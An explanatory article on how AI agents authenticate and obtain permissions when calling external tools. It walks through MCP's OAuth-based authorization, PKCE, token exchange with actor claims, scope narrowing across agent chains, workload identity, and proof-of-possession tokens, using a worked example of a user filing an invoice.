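# Authentication and permission legibility for AI agents that call external tools

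## What does a service learn when an AI agent calls it?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with only occasional human direction. A tool is a function the agent can call, and many tools reach an outside service such as a mail provider, a file store or a payment company. Before the service acts on a call, it needs authentication, which establishes who is making the request, and authorization, which determines what that caller may do. Both rely on a credential, such as a password, a key or a signed token, which the caller presents to back its claim.

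*Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram's position paper for a 2026 workshop on digital identity, sums up the receiving system's problem in one question: "who is acting, on whose authority, and within what limits?" Decades of practice supply an answer for people and ordinary applications, but Kalyanasundaram argues that organisations usually improvise one for agents. Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, which sells identity software and gains if buyers find the problem urgent, but the question is fair to ask of any agent.

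For example, a user named Ana might ask an assistant to find a supplier's March invoice in her mailbox and save it in the finance folder.

### From the model's output to a request

The assistant application sends Ana's request to a language model with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool takes. The model returns either text for Ana or the name of a tool with values for its arguments. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". The application reads the name and arguments from the model's output, runs the operation and includes the result in its next request to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of work in five steps, with the code also running "on the application side".

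Ana's task takes at least two rounds of this loop. In one round, the model picks a mail-search tool, and the application returns the message with the invoice attached. In a later round, the model picks a file-saving tool, `save_file`, and fills in a folder and a file name. Nothing has happened to the finance folder yet, because the application still has to parse the arguments and decide whether the call is valid. *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, an Aalto University course text, counts this boundary between the model's request and its execution among the main safeguards in such systems.

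Some tools run outside the application. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, and the application only reads the result. Even then, ordinary software performs the operation, not the model.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that connects AI applications to programs that offer tools. Its single message format replaces much of the separate code a developer would otherwise write for each service an assistant might need. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, South (2025) judged MCP to be more widely adopted than its rivals. The project's own release post reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is good evidence that MCP is widely used, but automated builds inflate download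 counts, so the figure is a poor guide to how many agents are at work.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles:

- The host is the application Ana has open. It creates the clients, coordinates the language model, enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions.
- A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server.
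- A server is a program that offers tools. It may run on Ana's machine or somewhere on the network.

Ana's assistant therefore runs one client for the mail server and another for the file server, and the host controls anything that passes between the two.

Where a server runs affects how it gets its credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard ways to carry messages. With stdio, the local method, the client launches the server as a process on the same machine and the two exchange lines of text. With Streamable HTTP, the remote method, each message travels as a web request to a network address. The messages mean the same thing in both cases, but the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) cover only HTTP. Under that document, local servers should take credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the machine where they run.

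A local server typically has a single client, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, so its developer can reasonably assume that calls come from whoever is using the machine. A remote server may have many clients and needs credentials to tell their users apart reliably, but it does not always require them. South reports that MCP's initial design had no authentication, and the July 2026 specification still makes authorization optional.

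There may also be another service behind the MCP server. Suppose the finance folder sits with a cloud storage company and the file server runs on Ana's laptop. The file server must then call the storage company, using a credential for that company. South describes this step as not yet fully standardised in MCP and often dependent on custom code. Unless the developer has arranged to pass on more information, the storage company sees a credential that belongs to Ana or to the file server's developer, and no sign that an agent started the chain of calls.

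### What arrives at the service

Suppose instead that the storage company runs the MCP server itself, so that the assistant calls it directly over the network. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* shows a tool call in the current format. Ana's call would have the same parts, plus a credential:

| Part of the request | In Ana's case | What the service can conclude |
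|---|---|---|
| Method and tool name | A call to `save_file` | The operation the caller wants |
| Arguments | The finance folder, a file name, the file | The object of the operation |
| Client name and version | "office-assistant", 1.0 | What the client's developer chose to call it |
| Credential | An access token in the request's authorization header | Whatever the token's issuer vouches for |

The client name is a label that any other program could send, so it doesn't prove who is calling. The credential is the only one of the four parts that lets the service verify something about the caller.

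An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that grants stated permissions at a stated service. An authorization server issues it after obtaining approval from Ana or her administrator under OAuth, the family of standards by which a user lets a program use a service without giving it a password. MCP requires the client to attach the token to every HTTP request. The July 2026 release also removed the opening handshake and the session that earlier versions used, so the service cannot rely on an identity it checked in an earlier request.

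So the client does the authenticating. The model produces only the `save_file` call and its arguments. The client then adds the token in code that the model does not run, so the model does not need to see the token. Agents that operate a browser or a desktop are an exception. They click and type inside a session that is already open, and South warns that they bypass the controls built into programming interfaces altogether.

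When the server receives a token, it must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server. If the token is missing, invalid or expired, the server returns HTTP status code 401. If the token passes, the server checks its scopes. A scope is a short string that names a permission, such as `files:read` or `files:write`, the specification's examples. If Ana's assistant has only `files:read`, the server refuses the save with status code 403 and, if it follows the recommendation, names the missing scope. Roughly, 401 means authentication failed and 403 means authorization failed, although the official label for 401 is "Unauthorized".

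A server can also refuse access before the model chooses a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so an assistant with only read access might never be offered `save_file`.

The file service doesn't receive Ana's sentence, because MCP's design keeps the full conversation with the host and gives each server only the context it needs. This protects Ana, since a storage company has no need to read her exchange about a supplier. But it also means that the service receives an instruction to save a named file in a named folder, with no evidence that anybody asked for that. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the client show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. None of the fields required in every request records whether Ana saw or confirmed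 anything.

Validating a token therefore does not check the model's choice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that proof of an agent's identity does not guarantee its conduct, because a model may respond differently to identical input.

### Whose credential is it?

A principal is a person, organisation or program that someone can identify and hold to a set of permissions. Ana is a principal, and the assistant could be one too if somebody has given it its own identity. Kalyanasundaram writes that in most deployments nobody has done this, so the agent either works inside the session of whoever started it or presents a static secret that no particular person or program owns.

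A static secret is a long-lived API key or personal access token that works for whoever holds it until someone revokes it. If the assistant's developer builds one such key into the product for all customers, the file service can verify that the caller holds the developer's key. Ana's save and a stranger's look the same to the service unless the developer adds something to distinguish them.

Impersonation means the agent uses the user's own credential, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. If Ana's agent saves an invoice in her file store, the log shows that Ana saved it. The agent can also do everything else that Ana can do there.

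In delegation, the agent presents a credential that names both itself and the principal who authorized it. If an assistant saves an invoice for Ana, the service can record that the assistant acted on her behalf, and can limit the assistant to a subset of her permissions.

South argues that delegation should replace impersonation because agents that act indistinguishably from users leave gaps in accountability. Even with delegation, "the agent" needs a precise definition. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured deployment (its instructions and the tools it may use), the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. A credential can verify one of these without verifying the rest. For instance, proof that a particular process is running on a particular machine does not establish that Ana authorised it to access her files.

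### Three readers of a permission

Suppose the assistant does hold `files:write`. The service reads that permission to enforce it. Ana, or an administrator at her company, reads it to decide whether to grant it. An auditor may read it months later, when someone asks how a document got into the finance folder.

The string `files:write` is enough for the service. It checks whether the token contains the string, and the company's code determines which operations that allows. Ana asked for one invoice in one folder, but she can't tell from the string whether the permission covers only that folder or every file she owns. The auditor must also find out what the string meant under the rules the service applied on the day of the call.

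A permission is legible if a reader can correctly tell what the agent may do, what it may act on, within what limits and until when. A permission that seems clear is not legible if the reader misunderstands it. Legibility also depends on who is reading, since a permission that is exact for a machine can be nearly useless to Ana.

Permissions are harder to grant to agents than to older software. South points out that a click or a completed form is a clear, auditable sign of what the user wants, whereas an agent has to infer its authority from loose instructions, such as a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a voice command. When Ana tells an assistant to file the March invoice, for example, somebody has to translate her request into permissions, and the available scopes may not include one that fits.

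### Well-known is not the same as standardised

Developers can build authentication and authorization in two broad ways, with a standard pattern or with bespoke credential handling. A standard pattern is published and widely implemented, and anyone can read and test its rules. Bespoke credential handling issues, stores or checks credentials in a way designed for one product or integration. MCP's authorization rules count as standard because they draw on ten published specifications, though two of those, including OAuth 2.1, are still drafts.

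South fears that vendors will build proprietary identity systems for agents, each with its own integration work and weaknesses. Kalyanasundaram would also extend existing standards and add new mechanisms only as a last resort. Otsuka and colleagues disagree, at least about the foundations. They argue that identity infrastructure for agents must be designed from first principles, not adapted from systems built for people. These are arguments from experts, not measurements of whether either approach helps people oversee agents better.

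API keys are well known but not standardised, so the two terms are not interchangeable. Nearly every developer has used an API key, and an auditor who finds one in a configuration file recognises it immediately. But each service decides what its keys look like, what they permit and when they expire, if they expire at all. To find out whether a key could have been used to delete the finance folder, the auditor has to consult that company's documentation, and perhaps its support desk. MCP, by contrast, relies on a standard that few people outside the field could describe. It requires clients to name the server for which they want a token, using a published OAuth extension called Resource Indicators.

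OAuth standardizes how a client asks for scopes and how a service reports that one is missing, but each service chooses its own scope names and what they cover. Two storage companies could both follow the standard while `files:write` grants access to a single folder at one and Ana's entire account at the other.

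## How does an agent obtain access through OAuth?

An authorization server must issue an access token before a file server can check it. MCP's authorization rules specify how a client gets a token for a remote server. The latest revision is dated 28 July 2026, and *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), an explainer from the identity vendor WorkOS, describes it as current as of September.

The server first refuses the client's call. The client then finds the authorization server, identifies itself, sends the user to approve the request, exchanges a code for a token and finally makes its call. In Ana's example, suppose a storage company runs the file server at `files.example` and its authorization server at `login.example`, and she has connected her assistant for the first time.

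### The first refusal

The client sends a request without a token, and the file server returns status code 401. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a header in that response can list the scopes the request needs, in this case `files:read`, and give the address of a document that describes the server.

The refusal keeps out callers with no credential. The scope in the header specifies which permissions the client needs, so that it doesn't request all of them by default. If the header names no scope, the client requests everything listed under `scopes_supported` in the server's description. According to the specification, that list is meant to contain only the permissions needed for basic use. But the storage company writes the list, and if it includes every permission, every new client will request them all.

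### Finding the authorization server

The server's description, called Protected Resource Metadata, lists at least one authorization server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the file server must either give the description's address in the 401 header or put the description at a "well-known" path that any client can work out from the server's address. The client then fetches a second document from the authorization server. This document lists where to send Ana for approval, where to redeem codes and which security features are available. Developers therefore don't have to build these addresses into their products or guess them.

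An attacker could publish a false version of the second document. To guard against this, each authorization server has an issuer identifier, a web address that serves as its name, and the client must reject any document whose issuer differs from the one it looked up. In the specification's example, a document at `attacker.example` lists `honest.example` as its issuer. Without the check, the client could record the attacker's addresses as the honest server's and later send codes to them.

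This check catches a false name but not an attacker who gives a true one. The file server also chooses which authorization server the client is sent to, so a compromised file server can direct the client to a login system that the attacker runs. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide to the project's Python software kit, describes one client that ignores the server's choice for this reason and requires its developer to configure the issuer in advance.

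### Registering the client

The authorization server must identify the application requesting access so that it can show Ana the application's name and send its response to the right place. It identifies the application by its client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways to get one.

With pre-registration, the assistant's maker arranges an ID with the storage company beforehand and builds it into the product, or Ana or her administrator registers the application on the storage company's site and types the details into the assistant. Pre-registration suits companies that already deal with each other, but it suits an open protocol less well because a hundred clients and a hundred authorization servers would need up to ten thousand arrangements.

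Dynamic Client Registration lets a client register without prior arrangement. The client sends a description of itself to the authorization server and immediately receives an ID, without any action from Ana. However, the server may have no evidence of the client's identity beyond that description. The July revision deprecates this method, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months before a deprecated feature can be removed, so it should remain until at least July 2027.

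The preferred method for a client and server with no prior relationship is a Client ID Metadata Document. The client ID is the document's web address, such as the address of a `client.json` file on the assistant maker's site. When the authorization server receives an ID in this form, it fetches the document, which must contain the same ID, the client's name and its redirect addresses. A redirect address is where the authorization server may send Ana's browser after she decides whether to grant access. The server checks that the ID in the document exactly matches the document's address and that the document lists the redirect address in the request.

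Parecki (2025), who co-wrote the draft standard, describes this as decentralised trust based on the domain name system, in which anyone who trusts the domain also trusts the client. The storage company can accept clients from any domain or only from domains it has approved.

| | Pre-registration | Client ID Metadata Document | Dynamic Client Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the ID | Prior arrangement with the authorization server | An address the client's maker controls | The authorization server, on request |
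| Basis for trust | The earlier arrangement | Control of the domain | Mostly the client's description of itself |
| If the authorization server changes | The client should report an error | The same ID still works | The client must register again |
| Order of preference | First | Second | Third, and deprecated |

Clients must store any credentials from the first and third methods under the name of the issuer that supplied them, and must never send them to another issuer. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* describes the failure this prevents as credential replay against the wrong authorization server. For example, a file server that names a new authorization server can't use the change to collect credentials issued by the old one.

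Metadata documents work best for clients that run on a web server. Such a client can keep a private key, publish the matching public key in its document, and so prove that it is the application the document describes. A desktop assistant can't protect a secret built into the program, because every customer has a copy. Its redirect address also usually points to `localhost`, the user's own computer, where another program could present the same client ID and receive the authorization code.

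Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the documents cannot prevent this by themselves. It requires the authorization server to display the redirect address's hostname and recommends an extra warning when all the redirect addresses are on `localhost`. The warning would help Ana only if she knew what `localhost` means.

### Ana's approval

The client opens a link to `login.example` in Ana's browser. The link contains the client ID, the redirect address and the requested scopes. Ana logs in on the storage company's page, so the assistant never handles her password. She then sees a page that names the assistant, and approves the request. Her approval is the only step in the procedure that requires a human decision.

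The authorization server must then check that the redirect address exactly matches a registered one. If it does, the server sends her browser there with an authorization code, a temporary string that the client can exchange for a token. Without this check, an attacker could alter the link and have the code sent to their own site. The client should also include a random `state` value in its request and discard any response that doesn't contain the same value.

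A more elaborate attack exploits the fact that one assistant may deal with several authorization servers. Suppose Ana also connects a file converter, and its dishonest operator runs an authorization server too:

1. The client records the operator's server as the one it is dealing with and sends Ana's browser there.
2. The operator's server forwards the browser to `login.example`. Ana sees a familiar page and approves.
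3. The storage company's code arrives at the client, which would now send it to the operator to redeem.

This is a mix-up attack. To prevent it, the authorization server returns its issuer identifier alongside the code, in a parameter called `iss`. The client compares this value, character for character, with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser. Here, `iss` contains `login.example`, but the client recorded the operator as the issuer, so it must stop before sending the code anywhere.

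The July revision requires clients to make this comparison, but only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`. If a response arrives without the parameter, the client rejects it only if the server had announced that it sends `iss`. In the converter example, the operator would have to make that announcement and has no reason to. Ana's protection therefore depends on the storage company sending `iss` voluntarily. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a later revision is expected to make the parameter mandatory.

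### Exchanging the code for a token

The code has passed through Ana's browser, where other software may have read it. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes a stolen code useless on its own.

Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it secret. It then computes the SHA-256 hash of the verifier and writes the result in base64url, an encoding that uses only characters safe in a web address. The result is the challenge, which goes into the link that Ana's browser opens. The PKCE standard, RFC 7636, gives this pair as its example:

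```
verifier    dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
challenge   E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. Each base64url character carries six of them, so the challenge is 43 characters long.

The authorization server stores the challenge with the code it issues. To redeem the code, the client contacts the server directly and sends both the code and the verifier. The server hashes the verifier and issues the token if the result matches the stored challenge, the string beginning `E9Melhoa`. A thief who copied both the code and the challenge would still lack the verifier, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a random input of this size from its SHA-256 hash.

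PKCE also stops an attacker from inserting a code from their own account into Ana's session. Otherwise, her assistant could save company invoices in the attacker's storage. The server tied the attacker's code to a different challenge, so the verifier in Ana's client won't match it.

PKCE has an older option, `plain`, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who reads the link has the verifier. MCP requires clients to use the hashed version, `S256`, whenever they are technically capable of it, and to refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list PKCE support.

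PKCE confirms that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the request, but it doesn't identify that program. Malicious software on Ana's laptop can start its own request under the assistant's client ID, generate its own verifier and pass the check. PKCE doesn't prevent the mix-up attack either, because the client sends the verifier to the attacker along with the code.

Along with the access token, the authorization server may issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without asking Ana again. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop applications, the server must replace the refresh token whenever the client uses it, which limits how long a stolen copy works.

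### One token, one server

This kind of access token works for whoever presents it. Suppose Ana's company runs a mail server and a file server that rely on the same authorization server. An attacker who controls the mail server sees every token her assistant sends there and could try those tokens on the file server.

The `resource` parameter prevents this. The client must use it to name the server it wants to reach, both when it sends Ana for approval and when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server records that name as the token's audience, which the file server checks before it accepts the token. If the authorization server doesn't support the parameter, the client must still send it, and the file server needs another way to verify that the token is meant for it.

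MCP also forbids a server from passing the client's token to another service. If the file server stores its documents with an outside provider, it must act as an OAuth client and obtain a separate token from that provider's authorization server. The provider can then check the token properly, and a leak at the provider doesn't expose the file server. But the rule doesn't require the second token to identify Ana's assistant, so the provider may know only that the file server called.

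Some servers that relay requests in this way use a single fixed client ID with the provider for all their callers. The provider may then treat an unfamiliar client as one that Ana has already approved, so the server must get her consent for each dynamically registered client before it forwards anything.

Once the client has its token, it resends the refused request with the token in a header. The rules prohibit putting the token in the URL's query string, which is sensible because many systems log full URLs.

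### Asking for more permission

So far, Ana's assistant has only `files:read`. It can look through the finance folder, but when it tries to save the invoice, the file server refuses again. In shortened form, the two refusals and the client's next request look like this:

```
first refusal    401   scope="files:read"
second refusal   403   error="insufficient_scope"  scope="files:write"
next request           scope="files:read files:write"
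```

After the second refusal, the client begins what MCP calls step-up authorization. It combines the scopes it requested earlier with those in the new refusal, sends Ana back to approve the combined set, and retries the save with the new token. It should give up after a few attempts. The server should list every scope the operation needs in one refusal, so that Ana doesn't have to approve them one at a time.

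Requesting the combined set of scopes lets a client keep the permissions it already has. A server only has to name the scopes for the current operation, so a client that requested exactly those would get a token for writing and lose the ability to read. The next read would fail, and the assistant would alternate between two tokens, with an approval page each time. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) links the rule to long-running agent work, in which a task needs further permissions as new information turns up.

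Under the same specification, clients should follow least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its work requires. Step-up authorization helps when the assistant requests permissions, since it doesn't request `files:write` until it has something to save. It helps much less afterward, because the procedure has no step for giving up a scope. If Ana's assistant needs to delete a duplicate in April, it may gain a deletion scope, and in May it will look up an invoice with a token that can also delete files. Each request was justified when the assistant made it, but the combined scopes allow more than any one of these tasks needs.

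Expiry offers limited protection, because a refresh token can renew the whole accumulated set of permissions. Refused permissions can also be requested again. One passage of the Model Context Protocol specification directs clients to keep the scopes that the user previously granted, but the procedure itself starts from the scopes that the client previously requested. A client that follows the procedure exactly could ask Ana in May for a permission she refused in April.

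Developers can do better within the rules, because combining scopes is only a recommendation and a client may handle the refusal in "other, appropriate ways". It could keep a narrow token for reading and use a broader one only to save. This takes more bookkeeping and perhaps more approvals than the recommended approach, which leaves the client with a single token that accumulates scopes.

### How the rules have changed

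MCP has reached this procedure in five revisions over about twenty months:

- **November 2024:** The first version had no authentication.
- **March 2025:** The protocol gained its first OAuth flow, with default addresses for clients to try if a server published no metadata.
- **June 2025:** Mandatory Protected Resource Metadata replaced the default addresses, according to Descope (2025), another identity vendor. The `resource` parameter also became compulsory, as WorkOS notes.
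- **November 2025:** Model Context Protocol added a second discovery method, from the login standard OpenID Connect, and requests for extra scopes during use. Client ID Metadata Documents became the recommended way to register, in line with a Model Context Protocol proposal that also reduced Dynamic Client Registration to an option.
- **July 2026:** Clients must check `iss` and keep credentials separate for each issuer. Dynamic Client Registration became deprecated.

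In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) attributes the July rules to lessons from confusion over token audiences and from confused-deputy failures, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none. Tabata counts six authorization changes in that revision and finds no fundamentally new concept among them, since OAuth deployments had recognised all of these problems for years. The remedies' long use elsewhere is a point in their favour, but MCP clients were in service for many months without them.

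A reviewer can learn little from the claim "supports MCP authorization" without a date. A client written to the March 2025 rules might send no `resource` parameter, and one written in early 2026 might ignore `iss`. Some of the specifications that MCP builds on are also still changing. Parecki and Smith (2026) published version 02 of their draft *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* on 6 July 2026, three weeks before an MCP revision that cites version 00.

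### Approval by an employer

Ana's approval makes sense for her personal files. At work, the same procedure requires every employee to judge every server separately. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, wrote that repeated consent prompts were among the biggest complaints from organisations using MCP. The post, dated 18 June, announced that an extension to address them was stable. The extension's normative text is in the project's `ext-auth` repository, and Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* summarises it.

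The extension gives the decision to the company's identity provider, the system through which staff log in to their work applications. An administrator lists the approved MCP servers there and sets who may use them. Ana logs in to her assistant with her work account in the morning, and when the assistant needs the file server, its client makes two requests:

1. It sends the identity provider proof of Ana's login and asks for access to that server. The provider checks her groups, her role and any other conditions. If the policy allows it, the provider returns a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. If not, it issues nothing.
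2. It presents the ID-JAG to the file server's authorization server, which verifies it and returns an ordinary access token.

Ana sees no approval page. In the example from the Model Context Protocol guide, the ID-JAG names the user, the client, the file server, the permitted scopes and the authorization server that should receive it. It expires after five minutes, and the authorization server accepts it only once. The client gets no refresh token, so it must go back to the identity provider whenever its access token runs out, and the company can refuse the request.

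This makes it much easier to cut off someone who leaves. Revocation takes effect immediately only for new tokens, although the Model Context Protocol summary says it does so across all clients. The file server checks the token it receives without contacting the identity provider about each call. In the guide's example, an access token lasts five minutes, so one issued just before Ana's dismissal could work for that long, or longer if the company allows longer-lived tokens.

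Central approval also means that an administrator approves access for whole departments rather than for a particular task. Ana wants one invoice filed, but the administrator decides which departments should have the file server before her task exists. Her assistant's access then follows her groups and roles, which may cover far more than the finance folder. The company gains a consistent policy and can keep personal accounts out of work tools, but it loses the only step where the person with the task had to look at the request.

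Adoption of the extension is partial. Model Context Protocol lists Okta as the first supported identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients, and servers from seven companies, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear. Okta sells identity software and employs Parecki, who praises the extension in the announcement. Clients have to add support explicitly, and Model Context Protocol states that such extensions are never active by default.

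### What the client ID identifies

This OAuth process applies only to remote servers whose operators have chosen to use it. The same assistant could pass every check above to reach the file server and then start a local mail server that uses a password from a settings file.

The procedure identifies the calling application but not the particular agent. Every installation of Ana's assistant presents the same metadata document, so they all share one client ID. If Ana runs one agent for invoices and another for travel inside that assistant, the authorization server treats both as a single client acting for her. Dynamic Client Registration, which metadata documents replace, could give each installation its own ID. Metadata documents provide better evidence of who made the software but weaker evidence of which copy is running.

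The enterprise extension has the same limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, the customer's identity provider puts one fixed client ID in every assertion, and the authorization server must already recognise that ID. The client in the Python guide has the ID `finance-agent`, but that is just the name someone registered the software under. A company could tell its agents apart by registering each one as a separate client, though MCP doesn't require this.

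## How can a service tell which agent is calling, and for whom?

A shared client ID can't show which of Ana's agents is calling. To record that a particular agent saved the invoice for her, the storage company needs a token that identifies both Ana and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), which developers usually call RFC 8693, defines such a token as part of a procedure for exchanging one token for another.

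### Ana's token, decoded

An access token often takes the form of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named statements, called claims, that the issuer signs. Anyone who holds an ordinary JWT can decode and read it, but changing a claim invalidates the signature. Decoded, the token for Ana's invoice might contain:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example",
  "aud":   "https://files.example",
  "sub":   "ana@company.example",
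  "scope": "files:write",
  "exp":   1775037900,
  "act":   { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
}
```

The `sub` (subject) claim names Ana, and the `act` (actor) claim names the agent working for her. The other claims give the issuer, the server that may accept the token, the permission and the expiry time. The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 10:05 UTC on 1 April 2026.

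To get this token, the assistant's client sends the authorization server two tokens it already holds, a subject token that represents Ana and an actor token that represents the assistant. The server validates both and applies its own policy on whether the assistant may act for Ana. Her token may also contain a `may_act` claim that identifies a party eligible to act for her, and the server can check whether the assistant is that party.

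If the client sends only Ana's token, the new token has no `act` claim and the result is impersonation. If the client sends both tokens, the new token still may not name both Ana and her assistant, because Jones and colleagues leave that choice to the authorization server. A product can support token exchange and never issue an `act` claim, so a company that wants to tell Ana from her assistant should check the tokens for that claim.

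The standard also lets each authorization server decide whether to authenticate the client that requests an exchange. Without that check, anyone who steals one token could exchange it for others.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the assistant finds the invoice but leaves the saving to a second agent, which knows the company's rules for naming finance documents. The assistant calls this filing agent with a token, and the filing agent exchanges that token for one it can use at `files.example`. The authorization server can preserve the history by putting one `act` claim inside another:

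```
"sub": "ana@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "filing-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one calling now, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest.

The file server may log the whole chain, but under RFC 8693 it must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the save. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the company stopped trusting the invoice assistant and configured the file server to refuse it. The file server can't refuse this token for that reason, because the current actor is the filing agent. Instead, the authorization server has to refuse the exchange when the filing agent requests it.

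The service therefore relies heavily on the authorization server's judgement, and the token contains little information for checking that judgement. A nested `act` entry identifies an actor but contains nothing about its permissions or expiry. The token above doesn't show when the assistant handed over the work, or whether the filing agent ended up with more authority than the assistant had.

### The narrowing rule

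Delegation shouldn't create authority. An agent working for Ana should be able to do something only if Ana may do it, the agent may do it, and the grant for this task includes it. As sets of permissions, the rule is an intersection:

```
E1 = U ∩ A1 ∩ T1

U    what Ana may do            mail:read  mail:send  files:read  files:write
A1   what the assistant may do  mail:read  files:read  files:write  files:delete
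T1   what the task was granted  mail:read  mail:send  files:write  files:delete

E1   what remains               mail:read  files:write
```

Each set blocks one action that the other two allow. Ana isn't allowed to delete files, so the assistant can't delete them for her, even though its own permissions and the grant both include deletion. The company doesn't let the assistant send mail, and the grant for this task doesn't include `files:read`.

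For the filing agent, the calculation starts from what remained after the first step:

```
E2 = E1 ∩ A2 ∩ T2

A2   what the filing agent may do     files:read  files:write  files:delete
T2   what the assistant passes on     files:read  files:write

E2   what remains                     files:write
```

The assistant tried to pass on `files:read`, which it didn't have for this task, and the intersection removed it. In general, each step gives E(n) = E(n−1) ∩ A(n) ∩ T(n), so the result can never grow.

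Now suppose the file server ignores the assistant, as RFC 8693 requires, and works out the filing agent's authority from Ana's permissions, the filing agent's permissions and the scopes it requested. The result, U ∩ A2 ∩ T2, is `files:read` and `files:write`, so the filing agent gains a permission that the assistant never had. The authorization server must prevent this by narrowing the scopes before it issues the token. RFC 8693 mentions that a new token might have narrower scopes, but doesn't require it. South's whitepaper lists such chains of agents among the unsolved risks because they lack a clear mechanism for reducing scope at each step.

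The arithmetic also assumes that all the sets use the same vocabulary, but different services may name their scopes differently. Numerical limits need a separate rule, which is usually that the lowest limit applies. If Ana may approve payments of up to €1,000 and her agent up to €200, the agent's limit is €200.

Agents that serve a whole team are harder to handle because it isn't clear whose permissions belong in U. If Ana and her colleague Ben share an agent in a chat channel, the intersection of their permissions may be too small for the agent to be useful, while the union would let Ben read Ana's files through the agent. Using the permissions of whoever made the latest request works better, but the agent may still repeat to Ben what it learned while working for Ana. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents.

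### An agent with no user present

Many agents run on a schedule or in response to an event. Suppose the filing agent tidies the finance folder every night. It has nobody to send to an approval page, so it uses OAuth's client credentials grant, in which a program authenticates to the authorization server as itself and receives a token for its own permissions. According to *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a draft on tracking agents inside an organisation's systems, the agent is typically the subject of the resulting token, and there is no `act` claim because nobody delegated anything.

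The agent still needs something to authenticate with. A client secret would do, but that is another long-lived string that somebody must store and replace. Workload identity avoids this. A workload is a running piece of software, and SPIFFE, a widely used open standard, gives each one a name and a short-lived document to prove it:

1. An administrator registers a rule. For example, any process that runs the approved filing software in the finance cluster gets the name `spiffe://company.example/filing-agent`.
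2. When the process starts, it asks an identity service on the same machine for its document. It sends no password. The identity service finds out from the operating system and the hosting platform what the process is.
3. If the process matches the rule, it receives a certificate or signed token with that name. The document typically lasts an hour or less, and the identity service keeps replacing it.

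The filing agent can then present this document to the authorization server instead of a secret. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has a working group called WIMSE for the related problem of workloads that call one another across systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) cites three of the group's drafts, which cover authentication by certificate, by signed web request and by a signed token sent with the request.

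A workload identity can show that the approved program is running on the company's machines. But someone can change the agent's instructions, or the model it calls over the network, without changing that identity.

A user's name in a token also doesn't prove that the user was involved. Under the rules that Tulshibagwale and colleagues propose, a workload may start a scheduled transaction for a user it chooses, and its proof of that user's identity may be unsigned data with a `sub` field. The issuer must authenticate the workload and check that it may make such requests, but a token with Ana's name in it could still authorize a change to the finance folder without her involvement.

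### Tying the token to a key

All the tokens in Ana's example so far are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If a thief copies the token with `invoice-assistant` in its `act` claim, the file server will treat the thief's program as the invoice assistant. Two published standards prevent this by tying the token to a private key that the agent keeps.

With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the client creates a public and a private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The file server checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint, so a copied token can't be used without the private key.

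Mutual TLS also ties a token to a key that the client holds. When the two programs open their encrypted connection, the client presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The token contains a fingerprint of that certificate. This suits a data centre where every workload already has a SPIFFE certificate. It's awkward when a gateway between the programs ends the encrypted connection, because the file server then receives the gateway's connection and not the agent's. A DPoP proof travels in a header, so a gateway can forward it.

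A DPoP proof is a signed statement that covers a request's method and address but not its body. An MCP client sends every tool call to the same address with the same method, so the proof doesn't show whether the client called `save_file` or `delete_file`. An attacker who intercepted both the token and a fresh proof could attach them to a different call, unless the server records each proof's identifier and refuses to accept it twice.

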